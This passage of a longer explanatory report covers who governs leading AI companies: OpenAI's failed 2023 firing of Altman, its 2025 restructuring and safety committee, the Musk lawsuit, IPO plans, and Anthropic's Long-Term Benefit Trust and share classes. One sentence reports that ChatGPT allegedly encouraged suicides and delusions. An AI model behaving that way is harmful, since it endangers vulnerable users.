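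The board gave in on Wednesday 22 November and reinstated Altman as chief executive. He did not regain his board seat until March 2024. D'Angelo stayed on the board. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever gave up their seats, and Bret Taylor, a technology executive, and Larry Summers, a former US treasury secretary, joined. Microsoft received the right to send an observer to board meetings.

### Legal power and practical power

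Neither Microsoft nor the employees had a vote on who ran OpenAI, but both could make the board's decision very costly.

| Who | Formal power over the chief executive | Practical power |
|---|---|---|
| The nonprofit board | Could hire and fire him | Depended on employees staying after it used its power |
| Microsoft | None | Supplied the computing power, held a licence to the technology and could hire the staff |
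| Other investors | None | Could campaign for his return and withhold future money |
| Employees | None | Could leave together |

Ana holds the only vote in the bakery. Suppose the supermarket next door owns the ovens, has a copy of every recipe and offers jobs to all the bakers. Ana can still legally dismiss the head baker, but if the others follow him to the supermarket, they can bake the same bread there and she will control an empty shop.

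OpenAI's directors were in much the same position. Microsoft had invested up to $13 billion in the company and held 49% of its for-profit business. Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI 'amateur city' in Musk-Altman feud* reports that Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, testified that Microsoft would still have a position in the technology if OpenAI imploded. Within 24 hours of the firing, Microsoft had finished the legal work for a subsidiary that could employ Altman, Brockman and many of their colleagues. The American Bazaar reports that Microsoft put the possible cost at nearly $25 billion, almost twice what it had invested in OpenAI. That averages about $32 million for each of OpenAI's 770 employees.

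Much of that sum would have gone to replace OpenAI equity. Journalists had reported that autumn that the investment firm Thrive Capital planned to buy employees' shares at a valuation of about $86 billion, a sale that would not happen if OpenAI collapsed. The employees had signed away any right to put their stakes above the Charter, but nobody had asked them to commit to staying. A *Harvard Law Review* critique cited by Fried and Reiter describes employees paid in equity as "superstakeholders" who will care more about profit than about the mission.

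Some employees signed the letter for reasons other than money. According to a press report reposted by Sarkari Forms, Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, testified that she signed because she feared her colleagues would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care even less about safety. Other employees may have admired Altman or followed their managers. Signing did not commit anyone to leave, so fewer employees would probably have left than signed.

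The board still had to take the threat seriously, because losing most of the staff to Microsoft could defeat the nonprofit's mission as well as the business. The same researchers would build similar models for a company that owed its duties to shareholders. Giving in could therefore be the less bad choice for directors who cared only about the mission. Toner testified that Microsoft's offer to hire everyone "changed the calculus for us" about how best to pursue that mission, according to California Insider.

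### Did the guardians defeat their own purpose?

Fried and Reiter group OpenAI's directors with the mission guardians at Ben & Jerry's. People usually worry that such guardians will do too little, because the company needs money and they will not want to scare off investors. Fried and Reiter argue that they may also do too much. Investors cannot replace them, and nobody can reward them for serving the mission well, because a benefit to humanity is too open-ended to measure. They can therefore risk a lot of other people's money on a poor plan and bear little of the loss.

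Fried and Reiter argue that OpenAI's governance arrangements harmed both investors and the company's safety goals. The firing nearly wiped out the value of investors' stakes. The directors had thought Altman could not be trusted to run a safe company, yet he stayed while most of them left. Sutskever and Murati, whom Fried and Reiter count among the more safety-minded leaders, later left to start competing companies. Fried and Reiter doubt that the crisis would have happened if investors had been able to choose the directors.

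The crisis endangered OpenAI's investors, but they ended up far richer. The company was worth more than $80 billion before the crisis and a reported $500 billion two years later. Fried and Reiter are careful to write that the guardians harmed "or at least endangered" investors, and even a danger that passes matters to someone deciding whether to invest.

The evidence of harm to the mission is stronger. Campbell testified that the new directors lacked the safety experience of the old ones. OpenAI broke up the team that worked on controlling very powerful AI shortly after Sutskever left in May 2024, and it dissolved her own team later that year. Jan Leike, another senior safety researcher, complained as he resigned that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products". These events followed the failed firing, but that does not prove the firing caused them. Sutskever said in his deposition that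 he left to pursue a new idea better suited to a new company. The directors could also argue that a chief executive who misled them had already made their oversight worthless, in which case the failed firing did less harm to the mission than Fried and Reiter suppose.

Their explanation also doesn't fit Sutskever well, although he started the effort to remove Altman. He held a stake in OpenAI, yet he wanted Altman fired, wrote the case against him and voted to remove him. He testified that he was not worried that weekend about losing his equity. His example does not refute the argument, because the other three votes came from Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo, but it makes it less likely that a financial stake would have prevented the attempt.

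Directors who answered to investors probably would have prevented it. Microsoft alone held almost half of the business and wanted Altman back. That would have spared OpenAI the crisis, but it would have done so by keeping a chief executive whom the directors believed to be deceiving them. Whether that would have been better for the public depends largely on whether they were right about him, and Fried and Reiter do not try to settle that. (Fried has also worked as an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes in their paper, as he discloses.)

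### Poor preparation or an impossible task?

Another reading is that the board's power to remove Altman was sound, but the board used it badly. Much of the evidence for this comes from Sutskever, who testified that the process was rushed because the directors were inexperienced in board matters. Most or all of his screenshots came from Murati. He repeated her claims about how Altman had left an earlier job without checking them with the colleague who had told her, and it did not occur to him to interview other people whom the memo named as witnesses.

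The memo alleged that Altman had lied about whether a new model, GPT-4 Turbo, needed an internal safety review. This was a serious charge for a board with a duty to humanity. David Schizer, a former law dean whom Musk's side paid as an expert, testified that a nonprofit board could not accept such conduct even if the model later proved safe. But Sutskever admitted that he had known about the episode only secondhand and did not know whether the model had gone through the review.

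OpenAI's own lawyer drew out most of these admissions, which suit the company's present management. Sutskever also still owned part of OpenAI and thought it was probably paying his legal fees. But he was admitting his own mistakes, and Nadella's evidence supports his account. Nadella, who called the episode "amateur city", testified that he had no warning of the firing and could not get clear answers from the directors about their reasons.

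The board misjudged the employees too. Sutskever had not expected them to feel strongly either way. While the directors kept their reasons vague, they heard that Altman and Brockman were calling employees and describing the firing as "an evil coup". The directors also put Murati in charge without making sure she would stand by the decision. She had supplied much of the evidence against Altman but later signed the letter calling for his return.

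The directors had some reason for secrecy before the vote. Four of the six supported removing Altman, the minimum for a majority, so he could have blocked his removal by winning over one of them. Consulting Microsoft or senior staff in advance might have given him the chance. The directors had less reason for secrecy once he was out. From Friday afternoon, they could have shown Murati's screenshots to senior staff or given Nadella specific examples. They may have held back because they feared a lawsuit or doubted evidence they had not checked.

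A respected successor and a well-documented case might have given Nadella reason to accept Altman's removal. Microsoft's early conduct is evidence against the strongest version of the opposite view, that neither would have mattered because Microsoft could hire the staff whatever the board told them. On Friday, Microsoft publicly backed Murati and the partnership, although it was privately pressing for Altman's return. According to California Insider, Nadella testified that he wanted to help the board get control of its own employees because a mass departure would be bad for both companies. Paying up to $25 billion to rebuild a team that already worked for Microsoft's partner was hardly his first choice.

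Better preparation could therefore have improved the board's chances, perhaps by a lot, but the directors would still have needed the employees' consent. They could probably have dismissed a chief executive whom most of the staff also distrusted. Altman, however, was popular, he had made his colleagues' shares very valuable, and Microsoft was ready to hire everyone who followed him. To remove him against the employees' wishes, the directors would have needed some control over where the employees went next, such as a promise from Microsoft not to hire them. OpenAI's documents gave the directors no such control.

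## What can the OpenAI Foundation decide since the 2025 restructuring?

Under the public terms of OpenAI's October 2025 restructuring, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints all the directors of OpenAI Group PBC, the for-profit business, and can remove them. It can block a sale of the business or a change to its mission, and one of its committees can halt the release of a model. Two state attorneys general can go to court if OpenAI breaks these terms. But the Foundation no longer manages the business itself, and nearly all of its directors also sit on the board of the company they oversee. The terms also do not stop employees from leaving together, the threat that defeated the nonprofit's board in 2023.

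### From the first plan to the recapitalization

In September 2024, news broke that Altman planned to take control of the business away from the nonprofit's board, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*. Under the plan OpenAI published that December, the business would become a public-benefit corporation and run itself, while the nonprofit would hire its own staff for charitable work in fields such as health care and education (Fortune, 2025). The nonprofit would have kept shares in the business, but with no more power than any other minority shareholder.

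OpenAI said it needed the change to raise money. According to Obsolete, a newsletter by a freelance journalist who followed the negotiations, the company told California's attorney general that many potential investors had declined to invest because of the nonprofit's control. Luigi Zingales, an economist at the University of Chicago, rejected that argument because investors could already earn up to 100 times their money. He thought the real purpose was to escape the duty to use AI for humanity's benefit.

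OpenAI could not carry out the plan alone, because state attorneys general police what nonprofits do with their assets. The nonprofit is a Delaware corporation, so Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, represents its beneficiaries. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes those beneficiaries as "all of humanity". California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, supervises charities that operate or hold assets in his state. Jennings opened a review in October 2024 and hired her own lawyers and financial adviser for it.

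Opponents therefore took their case to the attorneys general. In April 2025 the coalition Not For Private Gain, whose organisers included a former OpenAI employee, published an open letter against the plan. A separate group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned Bonta to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. In its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), OpenAI told him that the petition advanced "serious misconceptions" about its charitable focus.

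OpenAI had already dropped the most contested part of the plan by the time it sent that answer. On 5 May 2025 it announced that the nonprofit would keep control of the business. The Delaware Department of Justice credits this reversal partly to prompting by Jennings and Bonta. Not For Private Gain objected that the PBC's directors would still have no duty to put the mission first unless OpenAI wrote one into the new company's charter. Public Citizen's *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings* urged both officials to reject the revised plan as well, arguing that OpenAI had in practice operated as a for-profit company since at least November 2023.

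Five months of bargaining followed. In September the attorneys general wrote to OpenAI's board about reports that ChatGPT had encouraged suicides and murderous delusions, and warned that they would enforce its duty to deploy AI safely. OpenAI had leverage too. According to *Obsolete*, executives had told the *Wall Street Journal* that the company might leave California if it did not get its way, although Altman later said he had assured Bonta that OpenAI would not threaten to leave if Bonta sued.

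Bonta's office signed an agreement with OpenAI on 27 October 2025, and Jennings announced the next day that she would not object to the recapitalization. OpenAI then completed it, and investors and employees exchanged their capped profit interests for ordinary shares. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) compares the new structure with the first plan and with OpenAI's previous structure.

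| | 2019 to October 2025 | December 2024 plan | Since October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who manages the business | The nonprofit's board | The PBC's own board | The PBC's own board, which the Foundation appoints |
| How directors treat the mission | Above profit in every decision | At best, balanced against shareholders' interests | Mission alone in safety and security decisions; otherwise balanced |
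| Can the nonprofit stop a release? | Yes | No | Yes, through its committee |
| Who governs AGI | The nonprofit | Not mentioned | The nonprofit has no special right beyond its other powers |

### What the two states required

The *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) between California Attorney General Rob Bonta and the nonprofit sets out the state's terms in a contract of 28 clauses. Delaware Attorney General Kathy Jennings secured nearly the same commitments. Neither official endorsed the recapitalization. Bonta agreed not to object on condition that OpenAI had given him complete and accurate information, and he relied on its promises about how the new structure would work.

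Clause 2 gives the Foundation's board the sole power to appoint OpenAI Group's directors. This power comes with a special class of shares, Class N, which only the Foundation can decide to give up. The clause also lets the Foundation remove directors but doesn't make that power exclusive, although Obsolete and Transformer both reported that it was. Shareholders can also remove up to a third of the board in any twelve months by a two-thirds vote, according to Not For Private Gain, which cites OpenAI Group's charter.

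Shareholders would find such a vote hard to win. OpenAI's *Our structure* reports that when the recapitalization closed, the Foundation owned 26% of the shares, Microsoft roughly 27%, and employees and other investors the remaining 47%. If each share has one vote and the Foundation opposed a removal, holders of about nine-tenths of the other shares would have to support it, including Microsoft. The Foundation would then choose the replacement. The Foundation's protection weakens if new shares dilute its stake. If that stake fell to 10%, a removal would need the support of about three-quarters of the other shares.

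Clause 7 requires the Foundation's written approval before OpenAI Group can change its mission, sell itself or its main assets, issue more Class N shares, or amend its charter in a way that singles out the Foundation's rights. OpenAI Group's board and managers can decide ordinary business matters, such as prices, hiring and most contracts, without that approval.

Clause 8 departs the most from ordinary PBC law. On safety and security issues, it requires OpenAI Group's directors to consider only the mission, and not shareholders' money "or any other interest". The invented lab's directors could weigh their $2 billion against the expected harm of a release, but OpenAI's directors could not. They could still argue that a release serves the mission, for example because the money would pay for safety research or because a more careless rival would otherwise take the lead.

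Clauses 9 to 11 cover the Safety and Security Committee, a group of Foundation directors that oversees how OpenAI develops and releases models. It can require safeguards or halt a release, even when the risk thresholds in OpenAI's safety framework would allow it. Its chair must be a Foundation director who does not sit on OpenAI Group's board. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, was chair when the recapitalization closed.

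To separate the boards a little further, clause 14 required that within a year a second Foundation director serve only on the Foundation's board. Directors who serve on both boards must take annual training on their two sets of duties. A majority of OpenAI Group's directors must be independent of the company, though OpenAI Group's board decides who counts as independent.

The memorandum also requires members of a Foundation committee to be available to meet Bonta's staff twice a year, and senior managers to be available every quarter. OpenAI Group must publish an annual report on its progress towards the mission, which Delaware law does not require of other PBCs.

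The Foundation must also give Bonta at least 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a new mission for OpenAI Group, a serious cut in its own Class N rights, or a move of either headquarters out of California. He can hire experts to study the proposal at the Foundation's expense, and the notice does not count as filed until it contains all the material facts. The notice requirement does not let him veto the proposal, so if he objected, he would have to use the 21 days to persuade OpenAI or ask a court to stop it.

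If OpenAI breaks the agreement, California can sue in the San Francisco Superior Court. The memorandum sets no fines or automatic consequences, so a judge would have to decide on a remedy. Bonta also kept all his other powers over charities. Not For Private Gain interprets those powers broadly, arguing that either attorney general could intervene if the Foundation's directors kept OpenAI Group directors who undermined the mission, or if the committee allowed the release of a dangerous model for commercial reasons. A commercial motive would be difficult to prove, because directors who wanted the revenue could record reasons that referred only to the mission. The coalition therefore wanted the attorneys general to make the committee document its reasons when it made each important decision.

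### One halted release

Suppose OpenAI's managers want to release a model on Friday. It scored below every threshold in the company's safety framework in their tests, but the committee suspects that the tests missed something and wants to stop the release.

The committee has to know about a problem before it can act. Under the California Attorney General's memorandum, Kolter can attend OpenAI Group's board meetings and receives the information its directors receive. That doesn't help if managers keep a worrying result from the whole board, which is close to what the directors of 2023 said had happened to them. The Foundation can also ask for access to models, research and staff under a services agreement with OpenAI Group. If the two disagree about what the Foundation reasonably needs, the Foundation's board decides. The committee could in principle use this agreement to get its own tests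 run, but employees of the company it was checking might have to run them.

The power to halt the model comes from a resolution that the nonprofit's board passed on 15 September 2024. The memorandum confirms the power, but Not For Private Gain points out that the resolution is not public, so outsiders cannot check exactly what it covers. A separate contract makes the halt binding on the company. Without it, the committee would have no direct authority over OpenAI Group's managers, because the committee belongs to the Foundation. OpenAI had to give Bonta this contract and must send him any important changes.

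OpenAI Group's board might then discuss the halt. Its charter allows the directors to discuss the delay's effect on the mission but not its cost to shareholders. Angry shareholders could try to remove some of those directors by a two-thirds vote, but they could not remove the committee's members, who answer to the Foundation.

If Altman released the model anyway, the Foundation could sue over the contract, and OpenAI Group's board could dismiss him. Company bylaws from October 2025 made dismissal harder. It now requires a two-thirds vote of the directors who are not employees, rather than a simple majority of the nonprofit's board, according to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (2026). The article relies on an analysis by David Schizer, Musk's expert witness at the trial. The new rule would not have prevented Altman's firing in 2023, when all three directors from outside the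 company voted for it. But there are now eight outside directors, so three could block his dismissal. The Foundation could use its Class N shares to replace those three if its own board were willing.

Managers who wanted to overturn a halt would do best to persuade the Foundation's directors to give the committee new members or narrower powers. The Foundation would have to warn Bonta before materially changing the committee's authority, but no clause requires it to do so before replacing a member. Most of the directors voting would also be directors of the company that wanted to release the model. As Foundation directors, they owe their duty to the mission and the public, and an attorney general could sue them for breaching it, but the model might have been out for months by then.

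### Can the same people do both jobs?

Not For Private Gain gives the overlap between the two boards as the main reason to doubt the Foundation's control. When the restructuring closed, everyone on the Foundation's board except Kolter also sat on OpenAI Group's, so the power to dismiss OpenAI Group's directors belonged largely to those same directors. If they came to feel loyal mainly to the company, the coalition argues, the Foundation's power would do little except protect them from large shareholders such as Microsoft. The coalition cites a February 2025 *Financial Times* report that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit as a defence against a takeover bid by Musk.

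OpenAI says the overlap between the boards is meant "to avoid fragmented governance" and to make the mission and commercial success advance together. This has some merit, since the outside directors of 2023 knew too little about the company they controlled, and people who sit on both boards should know more. But the Foundation's separate powers matter only when the mission and commercial success conflict, and OpenAI's explanation assumes they won't. Todor Markov, a former OpenAI employee, gave Obsolete a better defence: the directors still have a legal duty to the mission when they act for the Foundation, and the attorneys general can enforce that duty however many other boards the directors sit on.

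Harvard law professor Jesse Fried told Gioino that Altman himself had selected the current board. This is somewhat too strong, because Adam D'Angelo joined before the 2023 crisis and voted to fire Altman. Fried's fear is nearly the opposite of the coalition's, though both could be right at different times. He does not expect these directors to do "anything crazy", but he thinks that investors have no more hold over them than they had over the directors in 2023, and that less friendly successors could one day cause another crisis.

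OpenAI Group's original eight-member board may not have had a majority of directors who were independent of the company. According to Obsolete, two watchdog groups documented that Bret Taylor, D'Angelo and Adebayo Ogunlesi run businesses that buy from OpenAI or could profit from its growth. Altman is an employee. If all four count as dependent on OpenAI, only four directors were independent, one short of a majority. OpenAI counts everyone except Altman as independent, and the memorandum leaves that judgement to OpenAI Group's board. A business tie may matter little if the director's company spends a trivial amount on ChatGPT.

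The mission comes first only in safety and security decisions. Not For Private Gain criticizes this limit because it leaves out lobbying, where OpenAI's commercial interests may also conflict with the public's. OpenAI's terms offer better protection than Ben & Jerry's terms did against managers who relabel a mission question as a financial one, because they define safety and security issues to include everything the committee decides. The mission-only rule therefore applies to any question the committee takes up, but if the committee leaves a question alone, OpenAI Group's board can decide that the matter is commercial and weigh it in the usual way.

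Some critics also noticed that OpenAI dropped the word "safely" from its mission statement during the restructuring. Fried told Gioino he thought this made little difference because the attorneys general had secured the safety powers separately. The Delaware Department of Justice still describes the nonprofit's mission as including the safe development of AGI.

Not For Private Gain called the outcome "inherently contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission" but a substantial improvement on the December 2024 plan. It welcomed the mission-only rule, the committee's power to halt releases and OpenAI's promise to follow its 2018 Charter. A lawyer in Jennings's office called the Charter "one of the key concessions" that Delaware won. But the coalition thinks the Charter's pledge to help a safety-conscious rival that is close to AGI does not legally bind OpenAI Group, because the pledge is not in the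 company's corporate charter.

The coalition also regretted that the nonprofit had lost its right to govern AGI, and it worried about the Foundation's incentives. The Foundation is supposed to slow the company down when necessary, but it would gain from fast growth because it will receive extra shares if OpenAI Group's share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. The coalition listed five things to watch over the following year, including a new Foundation director with relevant expertise, a full-time staff for the committee, and publication of the documents that define the committee's powers.

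### Changes to the boards

In the first well-known change of 2026, OpenAI strengthened the business side of its boards in July by naming two bank chief executives, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY, according to *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026). *OpenAI Expands Board With Fintech, Banking Leaders Ahead Of Potential IPO* (Asianet Newsable) reported that Vince was to chair the audit committee, which oversees the company's accounts. Larry Summers, who joined after the 2023 crisis, was no longer on OpenAI's list of directors by June.

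In September Paul Christiano joined the Foundation's board and the Safety and Security Committee. He is an AI safety researcher who helped develop a central method for training language models at OpenAI before leaving in 2021. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), he wrote that humans could lose control of AI catastrophically "in the very near term" and that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He added that his joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's practices, and asked people to judge the company by results they could check from outside.

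Christiano's appointment gave the coalition the kind of expert director it had asked for. It also matters for the promise to separate the boards, which fell due on 28 October 2026. Delaware's version requires at least two Foundation directors who do not sit on OpenAI Group's board, and Kolter and Christiano would satisfy it as long as Christiano stays off that board. California's version refers to a "current" Foundation director. Read strictly, that means someone who was already a Foundation director in October 2025 and would have to leave OpenAI Group's board, as OpenAI described the plan. Adding a newcomer with Christiano's background probably helps the committee more than reshuffling the existing directors would have.

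As one new member, Christiano cannot restrain a company with thousands of employees. The other directors on the Foundation's board, who also serve the company, could outvote him and Kolter. But Christiano can resign and explain why in public. He is widely respected in AI safety, so his resignation would embarrass OpenAI and give the attorneys general a reason to ask questions.

The attorneys general's work is harder to follow from outside. The memorandum requires OpenAI to meet California's officials throughout the year, but it does not require either side to publish what they discuss. A year without public action could mean that OpenAI kept its promises, that officials settled problems in private, or that they did not look closely.

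### Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk's lawsuit was the last serious attempt to have a court undo the restructuring. He had given OpenAI about $38 million in its early years and accused Altman, Greg Brockman, OpenAI and Microsoft of "stealing a charity". He also asked the court to remove Altman as chief executive. OpenAI objected that this request raised many new issues only weeks before the trial (Perlman, 2026, *OpenAI Says Musk Remedy Shift Leaves 'No Case Left To Try'*).

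After a three-week trial in Oakland, California, the jury deliberated for about two hours and found on 18 May 2026 that Musk had sued too late. He could not recover for harm that occurred before a cutoff date, which fell between August 2021 and August 2022 depending on the claim, and the jurors decided that any harm came earlier. The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it, as International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* reported.

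Because the case ended on timing, the court did not have to decide whether OpenAI had broken its founding commitments, according to International Business Times' *Elon Musk Refuses to Accept OpenAI Lawsuit Defeat*. The ruling left OpenAI's structure in place without approving it. Musk called the outcome a technicality and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. (The appeal that his company xAI brought there over the summer concerns trade secrets and is a separate case.)

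Musk's defeat made the attorneys general more important. Judge Gonzalez Rogers had earlier indicated that she could block the restructuring if Musk had the legal right to challenge it, Obsolete reported. Musk had the money and personal motive to test that in court, but few others do. Attorneys general Jennings and Bonta can act without having donated to OpenAI or owning shares in it, and OpenAI made its promises directly to them.

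### What would a stock-market listing change?

OpenAI said in June 2026 that it had confidentially filed paperwork with US securities regulators, the first formal step towards a listing, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI IPO Timeline Slips?*. It had hoped to go public later that year. By the end of June it was leaning towards 2027, because Altman wanted a valuation of at least $1 trillion and his advisers doubted that investors would pay it, according to a *New York Times* report summarised in The Decoder's *Altman won't go public for less than $1 trillion*.

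In September Altman gave a different reason. He ruled out an IPO in 2026, telling Fortune that "given everything happening with safety" it would be an "ill-advised moment to go public" (Garfinkle, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*). An Anthropic researcher had just resigned and publicly warned that AI companies were moving too fast. Both reasons may be true, but the reports about price came almost three months before the one about safety.

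After a listing, the Foundation alone would still appoint the directors, as long as it kept its Class N shares. But new shareholders would reduce its percentage of the ordinary shares, making it less able to block a two-thirds vote to remove directors. A listing would also cut the stake that shareholders need to sue over the balancing duty to $2 million. If they complained that a halted release had cost them money, the directors could answer that their charter forbids them to consider that loss.

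The public would probably learn more about the Foundation's powers if OpenAI held an IPO, because the company would have to explain them to investors in a prospectus, as Anthropic had to do with its special shares and its trust. The prospectus might include the details of the committee's authority that critics have asked for since 2025.

OpenAI also needs a lot of money, and a stock market listing could test the 2025 terms. It lost $38.5 billion in 2025 on revenue of about $13 billion, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI to delay IPO until 2027?*. If investors valued the company less because a committee can halt its releases, OpenAI would have a reason to ask for weaker terms. Fried told Gioino that in that case it "wouldn't surprise" him if OpenAI went back to the attorneys general to have the agreement modified.

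OpenAI cannot end the California agreement alone, since termination requires the written consent of both parties. It could offer the attorneys general something in exchange, as it did in 2025, when it promised to keep its headquarters in California. Both attorneys general are elected, so those who consider such a request may not be the ones who negotiated the original terms.

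## What can Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust decide?

The Long-Term Benefit Trust fills three of the seven seats on Anthropic's board by itself. It also nominates a fourth director, but a board committee that the founders will probably control has to agree. Through these directors, the Trust can influence anything the board decides. It cannot dismiss the chief executive, and unlike the OpenAI Foundation's safety committee, it has no power of its own to halt a model's release. Anthropic's seven co-founders have the deciding vote on the other three seats and on most questions that go to shareholders.

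### A board chosen by people without a stake

Anthropic's founders all came from OpenAI. Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, wrote most of OpenAI's Charter, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*. The founders made Anthropic a public-benefit corporation, which gives directors what Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* calls "legal latitude", but shareholders can normally replace directors who use it.

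In 2023 Anthropic therefore created a class of shares, Class T, and gave it to trustees with no financial interest in the company. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), written by the lawyers who designed the arrangement, describes it as an addition to the public-benefit form and says that Anthropic regarded it as "a kind of modest experiment".

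The Trust was to gain its board seats in stages. In early 2024 it elected one of five directors, and it was due to elect a second that July and a third in November, according to a comment under *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post by Zach Stein-Perlman, who wrote about AI companies' safety practices. On that schedule the Trust could have elected a majority of the board by the end of 2024, but Anthropic did not announce such a majority until 14 April 2026, when Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug maker Novartis, joined the board, which by then had seven seats.

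The majority lasted 38 days, until Jay Kreps, whom the Trust had also appointed, left the board on 22 May. The board had six directors when Anthropic listed its shares six months later.

Outsiders had trouble working out which directors the Trust had chosen. Anthropic's announcement of Chris Liddell's appointment in February did not mention the Trust. Ewan Kingston, a professor of business ethics, first assumed that the Trust had chosen Liddell, then decided that Anthropic was more likely counting Daniela Amodei, its president and a co-founder, as the Trust's choice. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), examines the charter in force shortly before the listing and places Liddell in a Trust seat and Amodei in a shareholder seat. That fits Anthropic's April claim that the Trust had chosen a majority of the board, since Liddell, Kreps, Narasimhan and Reed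 Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix, make four of seven.

### The trustees and the directors

Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. They consult Anthropic about new members, according to CIOL's *Anthropic Appoints Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar to AI Oversight Trust*. Anthropic's executives picked the first five trustees. Anthropic therefore has some say in who oversees it, though no one has described a formal veto.

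The Trust's membership changed quickly in 2026. Two founding trustees, Kanika Bahl and Zachary Robinson, left in January, when Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, joined. Ben Bernanke, who chaired the US Federal Reserve during the 2008 financial crisis, joined in July, according to Asianet Newsable's *Ben Bernanke Joins Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust*. By October Cuéllar had left and two of the five seats were empty. The Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs filled one on 21 October, five days before Anthropic published its prospectus. The other trustees are Bernanke; Neil Buddy Shah, who chairs the Trust and runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; and Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank, according to UA.News' *Astrophysicist Christopher Stubbs joins Anthropic trust*.

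None of the four made a career in AI safety research, although Anthropic puts AI safety first in its list of the trustees' intended expertise. Kingston thought the Trust was well equipped to judge foreign policy and economic disruption but less equipped to judge the danger of humans losing control of AI, though he noted that Bernanke had endorsed a book about it. The blogger thezvi called the Trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body. A physicist who has spent years advising the US government on defence technology may be better able than most people to question a safety test, but he would still need specialists to tell him which tests the company had left out.

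The trustees have no stake in Anthropic, but the directors they elect do. The table combines loops' list of seats with the holdings given in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. The values are rough estimates based on the offer price of $83.

| Director | Background | Who elected them before the listing | Holding after the offering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Co-founder and chief executive | Common shareholders | About $19.7 billion |
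| Daniela Amodei | Co-founder, president and chair of the board | Common shareholders | About $19.8 billion |
| Yasmin Razavi | Partner at the investment firm Spark Capital | Preferred shareholders | None in her own name; Spark's funds hold shares |
| Reed Hastings | Co-founder of Netflix | The Trust | About $0.8 million |
| Chris Liddell | Former finance chief of Microsoft and General Motors | The Trust | About $0.8 million |
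| Vas Narasimhan | Chief executive of Novartis | The Trust | About $14.6 million |
| Vacant | | The Trust | |

Hastings and Liddell also expressed interest in buying more shares in the offering, up to $300 million through a charitable fund that Hastings set up and up to $3 million through Liddell's family trust. These sums are small compared with the founders' wealth and perhaps with the directors' other wealth. Still, the directors who vote on a release stand to gain from it, while the trustees who choose them do not.

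### Five classes of shares

Anthropic's prospectus divides votes and money among five classes of shares.

| Class | Votes | Economic rights | Holder |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of the general vote in total | Yes | Public investors, founders and others |
| N | None, except where the law requires them | Same as Class A | Mainly business partners |
| E | On certain limited matters only | None | Employees other than the co-founders |
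| F | 50.1% of the general vote, on a single share | None | Founder LLC |
| T | Elects and removes the Trust's directors; generally no other votes | None | The Trust |

If a business partner sells its Class N shares to an unrelated buyer, the shares generally become Class A shares and the buyer can vote.

Founder LLC is a private company whose members are the seven co-founders. Each founder still at Anthropic has one vote on how to use the Class F share, regardless of the size of their holding, and a majority decides. Four founders can therefore direct 50.1% of the general vote, even against Dario and Daniela Amodei. At SpaceX, Musk can use his votes without anyone else's agreement.

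The founders wanted the extra votes because their own stakes are small. Dario Amodei owns about 2% of the company, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*. After the offering, each founder's ordinary shares carry 1.6% of the total vote, or about 11% for all seven. With the Class F share's 50.1%, they have about 61% if they all agree. Anthropic can issue any number of new shares without reducing that 50.1%, so the founders can raise money for computing power and keep control.

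The Class F share also determines who fills the board seats that the Trust doesn't. Before the listing, investors with voting preferred shares elected Razavi, and now the founders can replace her. Anthropic acknowledged in its prospectus that the structure could make it harder for shareholders to remove directors or for an outsider to buy the company, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights through Founder LLC*.

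### When the Trust wants to stop a release

CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body* reports that the Trust advises the company's leaders on major decisions about AI risks. If Anthropic's managers planned to release a model that the trustees thought was too dangerous, the trustees would probably start by asking for a delay. If the founders refused, the trustees would have to rely on the directors.

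Under Anthropic's prospectus, the Trust can "generally" elect and remove a majority of the seven-member board, which most press accounts count as four seats against three. La Nación's *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* reports that the Trust elects only three directors alone. The other shareholders elect three more, and the founders hold a majority of those shareholders' votes. The Trust nominates the seventh director but cannot appoint or remove that person without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders will probably control.

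Directors owe duties to the company and do not have to vote as the people who elected them would like. One of the Trust's directors might think the release is safe. But suppose that the Trust's three directors want to stop it and the other three want to go ahead.

| The seventh seat | For stopping | Against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A director who agrees with the Trust | 4 | 3 | The board stops the release |
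| A director who agrees with the founders | 3 | 4 | The release goes ahead |
| Empty, and the chief executive breaks ties | 3 | 3, plus the tie-break | The release goes ahead |
| Empty, and nobody breaks ties | 3 | 3 | The motion to stop it fails |

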